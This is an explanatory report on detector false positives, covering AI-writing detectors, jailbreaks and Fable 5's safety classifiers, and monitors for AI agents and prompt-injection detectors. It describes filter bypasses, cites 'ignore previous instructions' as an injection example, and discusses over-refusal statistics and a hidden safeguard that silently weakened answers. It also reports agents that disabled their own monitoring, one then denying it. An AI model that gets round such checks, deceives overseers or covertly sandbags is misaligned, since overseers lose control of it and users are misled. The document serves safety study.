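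Humanizers make this reliance on scores more dangerous. Suppose AI wrote half of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 60% of the AI essays and 1% of the human ones. It flags 300 AI essays and five human ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. If every cheat starts using a humanizer and the detector catches only 4% of them, it flags 20 AI essays and the same five human ones, so only 80% of its flags are correct. Honest students are no more likely to be flagged than before, but a university that treats every flag as proof will now be wrong about one in five of the students it accuses.

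Many accusations also come from disagreement about how writers may use AI. In August 2026 the student newspaper at the University of California, Berkeley, used Pangram to check an article by the mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova, and the detector rated it 33% AI-generated. She said she had used AI only to help edit it. Two months later, Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell, resigned after a detector flagged some of his published writing. He admitted using a language model but said the ideas were his own. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that academics still haven't agreed on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, a question that a more accurate detector can't settle.

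Some universities have responded to evasion and false accusations by loosening their screening. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts, which also cover ordinary plagiarism checks. This resembles the theoretical case in which a detector becomes so weak that an institution does better by dropping most of its screening. At Washington State, which cancelled Turnitin's AI detection, a post to the faculty senate, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that staff were facing substantial unauthorised use of AI, especially in online courses.

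### Why some gates coped better

| Gate | Evidence added | How a mistake comes to light | Second check | Who pays for a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Sender's identity and record | User marks mail "not spam" | Looking in the spam folder | Sender and recipient, and the provider if users leave |
| Card payments | Customer's phone or fingerprint | Customer passes the check or calls the bank | A code, usually within a minute | Customer, shop and bank |
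| CAPTCHAs | Visitor's behaviour | Often never, because the visitor leaves | Another puzzle | Visitor, and the website if it loses a customer |
| AI-writing detectors | Traces of humanizers | Student contests the accusation | Reviewing drafts or holding a hearing | Mostly the student |

Spam filters and card payments have all four advantages, so these cases can't show how much each one contributes. New evidence probably matters most, because it can reduce both kinds of error at once. Fast feedback and a financial stake mainly help an operator notice that its threshold is too strict.

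A second check helps only if it tests something that the attacker can't also fake. A bank can send a code to the customer's phone, which a thief with a stolen card number usually doesn't have, but a bot that can solve one picture puzzle can solve another. Universities have a useful second check, since a student who wrote an essay can usually produce drafts and explain the argument. However, this takes a teacher far longer than it takes a bank to send a code, and the teacher gains little from finding out that the student was honest.

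## What have jailbreaks done to the safety filters on AI models?

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent. The threat of jailbreaks has led developers to accept filters that refuse many harmless requests. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. At launch, its filters blocked most questions about biology. Three weeks later, after researchers found a way past the filters, Anthropic made them stricter about computer code. By November, Anthropic had removed most of these blocks and reported that the filters were as hard to get past as before.

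### How a filter works

Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, but training doesn't stop every jailbreak, so many developers also add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check the conversation. One classifier might score the user's request before the model answers. Another might score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway through. If a score crosses the threshold, the filter refuses the request or sends it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model or its filter turns down harmless requests.

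Checking every message with a large classifier takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic uses two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, describes how these stages work for cybersecurity. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on any that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, along with the probe's output, and decides which to block.

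Two stages can also reduce false positives. Suppose the probe sends 5% of harmless conversations to the second stage, which wrongly blocks 1% of those. The filter then blocks 0.05% of harmless conversations. But a harmful conversation has to set off both stages to be blocked. If the probe catches 99% of harmful conversations and the second stage catches 95% of what it receives, the filter catches about 94%.

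### From dangerous words to dangerous requests

Early models' refusals of harmless requests had little to do with jailbreaks. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a test with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them because it had learned to avoid certain words.

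For OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues used AI to write 80,000 harmless prompts that models might refuse. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation was almost 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One would expect this pattern if developers were mostly moving the threshold and not improving the detector.

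Anthropic tried to build a better detector with its constitutional classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what content to allow and block. An AI model then generated many examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. When a new attack appeared, they could change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

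The table shows Anthropic's results. A universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

| Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Universal jailbreaks found by testers |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 44% | None in more than 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | One in about 3,700 hours |
| Successor, January 2026 | 0.05% | None in about 1,700 hours |

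A filter that refused 44% of ordinary traffic would have been unusable as a product. The improved version was usable, but a participant in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic may have given up some security. The testers had different tasks and prizes, so the hours they spent trying to break the filters are hard to compare. Still, if Anthropic had cut the successor's refusal rate to 0.05% only by loosening the threshold, testers should have found it much easier to break.

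It was fairly easy for these classifiers to block attackers without rejecting many honest users, because they covered a narrow range of questions about weapons of mass destruction, and few honest people ask anything similar. This is harder in cybersecurity and biology, because programmers look for security flaws every day and millions of students take biology.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was offered only to selected security organisations. Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model quickly. They triggered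 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

In July Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filter should and should not block.

| Type of request | Examples | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage | Blocks it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Blocks it |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Blocks a large fraction |
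| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, studying past attacks | Should allow it, but sometimes blocks it |

Anthropic created a safety margin by blocking much of the third group. Requests in the margin are probably harmless, but blocking them makes it less likely that a more dangerous request slips through. An attacker whose jailbreak gets only slightly past the filter reaches the margin, not the dangerous material. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

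The second group includes many honest people. A security tester whose client has asked for a break-in test is doing nothing wrong, but the filter has no access to the contract and blocks the request. Anthropic counts this block as correct because its policy is to stop such requests from the general public, though for the tester it is a false positive.

The 5% average is also a poor guide to how often any particular user triggers a fallback. If biology made up 4% of sessions and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that fallbacks were about this concentrated. The tester gave Fable 5 fifteen exam questions in each of eight subjects.

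| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test was small and captured the filter at a single moment, but the filter blocked schoolwork more often than virology, so it was clearly responding more to a question's subject than to its danger. Similarly, a journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" got a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that error.

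Professional testers also triggered the filters. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. Another company, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's result conflicts with the anonymous tester's result for computer security, perhaps because its questions asked for more practical work than fact-based exam questions do.

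Fable 5 scored 93% in Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. The score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. Refusals would hardly have affected a student using Anthropic's app, because the app switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and Opus was usually right. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly had to set up this fallback themselves, or they got no answer when Fable refused.

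### Why Anthropic accepted so many false positives

Some attackers are capable. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

Anthropic's main worry in biology was weapons. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the model could give a malicious user help they couldn't find anywhere else, and that such a user would disguise the work as ordinary research. Real medical research can also look dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably tell medical research from weapons work, so it could either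 block nearly all of biology at first or withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

A simple calculation supports this choice. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs the user $1 in wasted time, and a harmful request that gets through does $1 million of damage on average. The filter should then block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly all its blocks would be false positives, but the filter would still do more good than harm. If a fallback cuts the cost of a wrongful block to 10 cents, the break-even chance drops to one in ten million. So a fallback makes each false positive less harmful, but it also gives the developer a reason to accept more of them.

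The calculation depends on the $1 million figure, which nobody can estimate well. It should include only the damage that Fable 5 adds to what an attacker could do with a weaker model or a textbook. That added damage is zero for a question about giraffes, but it could be enormous for a question about how to assemble a virus. If it is, the broad filter looks much more reasonable.

The filters most hindered the honest users who had the most to gain from a better model. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. The cybersecurity company FireCompass called it "one of the least useful flagships Anthropic has shipped". Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* advises security teams to send security work straight to the older Opus 4.8, to avoid a switch from Fable in the middle of a task.

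### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests for help with building advanced language models. When the safeguard detected such a request, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer and didn't tell the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

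AI researchers objected to the covert limits within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

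One argument for hiding a safeguard is that it could catch fewer honest users. Attackers who see a block know to try something else, but those who get a mediocre answer may not realise that a filter was triggered. If they learn less from a hidden filter, the developer may be able to aim it more narrowly.

But an honest user who receives a weakened answer doesn't know to complain, so the developer of a hidden filter doesn't get the reports it needs to find false positives. The 0.03% was an estimate of all the traffic affected, and it did not show how much of that traffic was false positives. Users who knew about the safeguard also had reason to distrust any poor answer about AI.

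On 10 June Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats. This fits the argument that a visible filter has to be broader, though the spokesperson didn't explicitly give visibility as the reason. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have stopped refusing these requests.

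### A bypass, a suspension and a stricter filter

In its system card, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. SC Media reports that the filters blocked every offensive task in tests that made no effort to get around them. When an automated attacker could try for up to 400 turns and go back whenever the filter blocked it, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, mostly on simple tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

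On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the filters and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

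Anthropic tested other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check its results.

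The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

This is unusually direct evidence for the last two links of the claim, because Anthropic said that it had tightened a gate in response to a bypass and that honest users were worse off as a result. The first two links are odder, because the people who got through were researchers, and they apparently gained nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model. On the severity scale that Anthropic proposed a few days later, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. Anthropic tightened the filter anyway, while working with a government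 that had just taken Anthropic's best model off the market.

The suspension also blocked far more honest users than any classifier did. For 19 days, nobody except Anthropic partners whose access had been restored could use the model, even for harmless tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

### Better filters or looser rules?

Anthropic then loosened the filters three times.

| When | What changed | Reduction reported by Anthropic |
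|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Release of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
| November | Release of Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these reductions apply to the same kinds of use, they multiply, which would leave biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch and cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their level before September. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times.

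The August change came mostly from a better classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then explain a blood test or help with biology homework. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no figures.

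The September change is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says that some users could see the 60% reduction, while Kelly quotes Anthropic as calling it an average for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

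A request that the old filter blocked on purpose could now get through, which reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. The system card also contains evidence of better accuracy. Anthropic had never meant to block purely defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws, and Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of them. But the system card doesn't divide the 60% reduction between the two causes.

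The new policy also makes the June suspension look strange. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. If these were in source code, most of what had counted as a bypass in June was allowed by September.

Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. This could happen if the classifier has become better at recognising clearly safe requests. Security doesn't seem to have suffered much. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and could not get a complete working exploit from it alone. An automated attacker built by another company, Gray Swan, asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got something useful on only two, both dual-use.

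Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to find known vulnerabilities in sample code, but Anthropic didn't count this as a failure because its rules now allowed it. Looser rules can therefore make a filter look better by reducing both false positives and the number of attacks counted as successful.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the false positives. Axios described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

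*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as the previous version's. The filters still block penetration tests and most biology research. Vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos, but everyone else has to use a weaker model for this work.

Honest users, such as biology students, can also be charged for requests that a filter blocks by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology filter stops. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and only in categories where it says false positives are rarest. The biology filter also checks files and search results, so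 a passage in somebody else's document can trigger the block.

### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic publishes a measure of over-refusal, but it leaves out the classifiers, the separate filters that users also face. On harmless requests about sensitive topics, Fable 5.1 refused 0% when testers used the model directly and 0.34% in Anthropic's app. The rates for Fable 5 in the same table were 0.01% and 0.59%. Fable 5's filter stopped all 15 school biology questions in the anonymous test, so someone who relied on these rates would underestimate how often users had harmless questions blocked.

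The reductions also come without a baseline. A 60% drop could mean a fall from ten wrongful blocks per hundred sessions to four, or from one per thousand to 0.4. Anthropic also counts all blocks, including correct ones, so even the baseline wouldn't be a false positive rate.

The most important missing figure is the false negative rate, the share of harmful requests that get through in real use. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in one of Anthropic's own test sets, but attackers also try things that aren't in a test set. Banks hear from their customers about most of the fraud they miss, but an AI company may never hear about a harmful answer, because the conversation looks like thousands of ordinary ones and the person who got the answer won't report it.

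Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic have published partial figures for a different kind of check. After Fable 5 responds, too late to stop the answer, the model assesses whether the conversation was potentially harmful. This flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures exclude attacks that both the check and the classifier miss. Since June, the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so some attackers had been getting past those methods.

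In April 2025, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models with a filter for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours collecting dangerous conversations with the models, and in a simulation the filter blocked 98.7% of those conversations. OpenAI pointed out that the simulation did not account for people who try a different prompt after being blocked.

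## Do the same pressures act on monitors that check AI agents' actions?

Some of the same pressures act on monitors, but the published evidence shows at least as much pressure to loosen them as to tighten them. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and reading web pages. A monitor checks these actions, whereas the filters on Fable 5 check users' requests. When a monitor blocks a harmless action, it delays the legitimate work of whoever set the task. That person can often switch the monitor off or use another company's agent, but a family on child benefit has no such options.

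### What a monitor reads and what it can do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which a monitor makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can review and undo.
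2. An AI classifier examines everything else. A quick first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the run.

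The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, because an outsider may have planted instructions there (prompt injection). A separate detector scans that material and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. When an action would reach outside the sandbox, a monitor called Auto-review can decide, in place of the user, whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the monitor reads the agent's visible updates and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. This context can help the monitor recognise a legitimate request, but planted instructions can also reach the monitor through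 it.

Other monitors raise alarms for people to investigate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for agents inside the company. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a response by people.

Whether a block is a false positive can depend on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project, and the agent started deleting the copies on a shared server. Anthropic wants the monitor to block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who did mean the shared copies would consider the block a mistake. The monitor is instructed to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, so honest users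 are most likely to be blocked when their requests are vague.

### False alarms over long runs

If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, an honest run of 200 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance of a false alarm during a task is under 10% with 20 actions and over 99% with 1,000. Users will therefore see more false alarms per task as agents take on longer tasks, even if nobody tightens the monitor and no attacker appears.

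The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster. A monitor that doesn't recognise a company's own file server may block every upload to it but raise no false alarms for users who upload nothing. Fewer runs then have false alarms, but each of those runs has several.

Clustering matters because of the rule about three blocks in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of the monitor wrongly blocking all of any three given actions would be about one in eight million. But a blocked agent usually tries another way of doing the same thing. If the monitor also wrongly blocks half of those attempts, a quarter of all false alarms will turn into three in a row. A user at the keyboard can sort this out quickly, but one who left the agent running overnight will find the job unfinished in the morning.

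At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions from mid-May 2026 included a block. This figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistakes, though Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents it as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". If each session had about 26 checked actions, a monitor that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would produce a block in about 10% of sessions, even if no agent did anything dangerous.

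False alarms are a bigger problem when people have to investigate each one. Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Even that monitor would have to be very accurate. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of runs of 200 actions each, it could wrongly flag only about one action in 200,000, a thousandth of the rate in the first example. If a second check, like the second stage of Fable 5's filters, removed 95% of the false alarms and one of the real ones, people would have 58 alarms to read, eight of them real.

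OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. At best, the models caught about 98% of cases, but they raised roughly 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40% of their alarms were correct. That share would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where misbehaviour is rarer.

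### How often monitors are wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions: actions from its employees' ordinary work, real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Actions tested | Number | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
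| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic chose this tradeoff over keeping the stricter version. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

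Anthropic's employees may also be unusually easy to monitor, since the company knows its own systems. By default, auto mode treats only the project the user is working on as trusted, so a company that hasn't listed its other servers as safe may see more wrongful blocks.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test at OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They took agents' requests to act outside the sandbox from employees' work in March 2026 and counted an error when Auto-review rejected something a user had approved. The error rate was 0.9%, though they don't report the sample size. Some of those rejections may have been right, because users approve nearly everything.

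Auto-review rejected only 0.07% of all actions, including those that never left the sandbox. In the post's example of 10,000 actions, the agent takes 9,280 inside the sandbox and asks to take the other 720 outside it. Auto-review rejects seven of these requests, after which the agent finds another way in four cases and asks the user in three. So a developer can report a rejection rate of 0.9% or 0.07% for the same monitor, depending on whether it counts the actions taken inside the sandbox.

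The definition of harm also affects the results. Auto-review rejected 99.3% of invented prompt injections that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional attempts it missed weren't serious enough to block.

Monitors can do much worse in harder tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of auto mode with 128 scenarios. The scenarios differed in factors such as how many things a command could affect and how sensitive the system was. Another Claude model judged the agent's 253 actions, and people verified its judgements. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (19.8%) and allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%).

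Nearly half of those misses were actions the classifier never checked. Of the 160 actions it did check, it still blocked 32% of the safe ones and allowed 70% of the unsafe ones. The test concentrated on borderline cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. But they show that a user with an unusual or loosely worded task may get much worse results than the 0.4% average suggests.

Honest failures also cause false alarms, because a failed attempt can look like cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) gave an AI judge the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had exploited the test. The sample covered 26 tasks and apparently included 40 honest runs and 40 dishonest ones. The judge wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs and missed 65% of the dishonest ones, which is worse than random guessing. It had no record of what had happened on the computer that ran the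 test, which often determined whether an attempt had really affected the score.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling hacking from honest failure. The paper's main standard for success still allowed a monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures. At that rate, a monitor would often mistake an agent's struggle with a hard but legitimate task for cheating.

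### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Prompt-injection detectors scan text for planted instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". Harmless text can contain some of the same words. For example, a programmer might ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure how often detectors wrongly flag such text.

They compared collections of attacks and ordinary text to find words much more common in the attacks, then had an AI model and three security experts narrow down the list. A language model wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of these words. People checked that the texts were safe, so any that a detector flagged was a false positive. The table also gives results for ordinary harmless text and for real attacks from other collections.

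| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but flagged 336 of the 339 NotInject texts, while LlamaGuard3 flagged only one but missed most attacks. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

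InjecGuard's development gives unusually direct evidence that preparing for attacks can hurt honest users. Li and Liu noticed that their training data contained few attacks hidden in formats such as spreadsheets and emails, so they added examples in 17 formats. The share of attacks the detector missed then fell from 30% to 24%, and the share of ordinary harmless texts it flagged fell from 21% to 19%. But the share of NotInject texts it flagged rose from 25% to 36%. A developer whose harmless test texts were all ordinary would have thought that both kinds of error had become less common.

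Li and Liu largely fixed this problem. They fed the detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find the words it wrongly treated as attacks. They then added 1,000 harmless texts containing those words to the training data and retrained the detector. It then flagged 13% of the NotInject texts and missed slightly fewer attacks than before. The benchmark may exaggerate the improvement, because the same language model wrote both the new training texts and the test from the same kind of instructions.

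Newer models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged two of the 113 texts with one suspicious word and 12 of the 113 with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But these are general safety filters, and LlamaGuard3's results show that a filter can score well on NotInject by overlooking real injections.

Accuracy can be just as misleading in tests with real attackers. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people attacked an AI email assistant and adapted their messages to its defences. In the first phase, 0.8% of attempts fully succeeded, and in the second, 0.3%. A detector for successful attacks could therefore be more than 99% accurate without ever flagging one.

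### Why developers loosen monitors

Asking for approval before every risky action is the strictest kind of monitoring, but users soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they do exercise judgement when a question seems worth their time.

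Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. Axelsson had expected the same decline in security officers who faced mostly false alarms. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also doesn't show how often auto mode wrongly blocked their harmless commands.

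Users also avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of its command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules allow nearly anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

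A looser monitor can therefore stop more harm than a strict one. If harmful actions are equally common among all users, a strict monitor that catches 95% of them when it is on, but that 30% of users switch off, catches about 67% overall. A looser monitor that catches 85%, and that 5% of users switch off, catches about 81%.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, openly made this choice for a system that checks code and comments on possible errors. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy system. They judged each comment by its expected value:

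value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking it costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If a correct comment saves $10,000 instead, a 0.3% chance is enough.

The result also depends on whose losses the formula counts. If an agent leaks a company's customer records, the customers suffer much of the harm, but a false alarm bothers only the programmer. A developer that listens mainly to programmers will set the threshold too loosely. HMRC had the opposite problem, because it counted the money it saved but not the harm the checks did to families.

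OpenAI's practice supports this explanation, because the company chooses stricter checks when no customer has to put up with the false alarms. It puts catching mistakes first and tolerates false alarms in the automated checks it uses while training its models, but it reverses those priorities when the system comments on people's work.

### Pressure to tighten

Developers also have reasons to make monitors stricter. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi that the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems. But more computing power can make a detector better, so the move doesn't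 necessarily mean more false alarms.

Anthropic has tightened auto mode in response to simulated attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, planted attacks in records of real programming work and showed Anthropic which ones auto mode's classifier had missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether the destination of an upload was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

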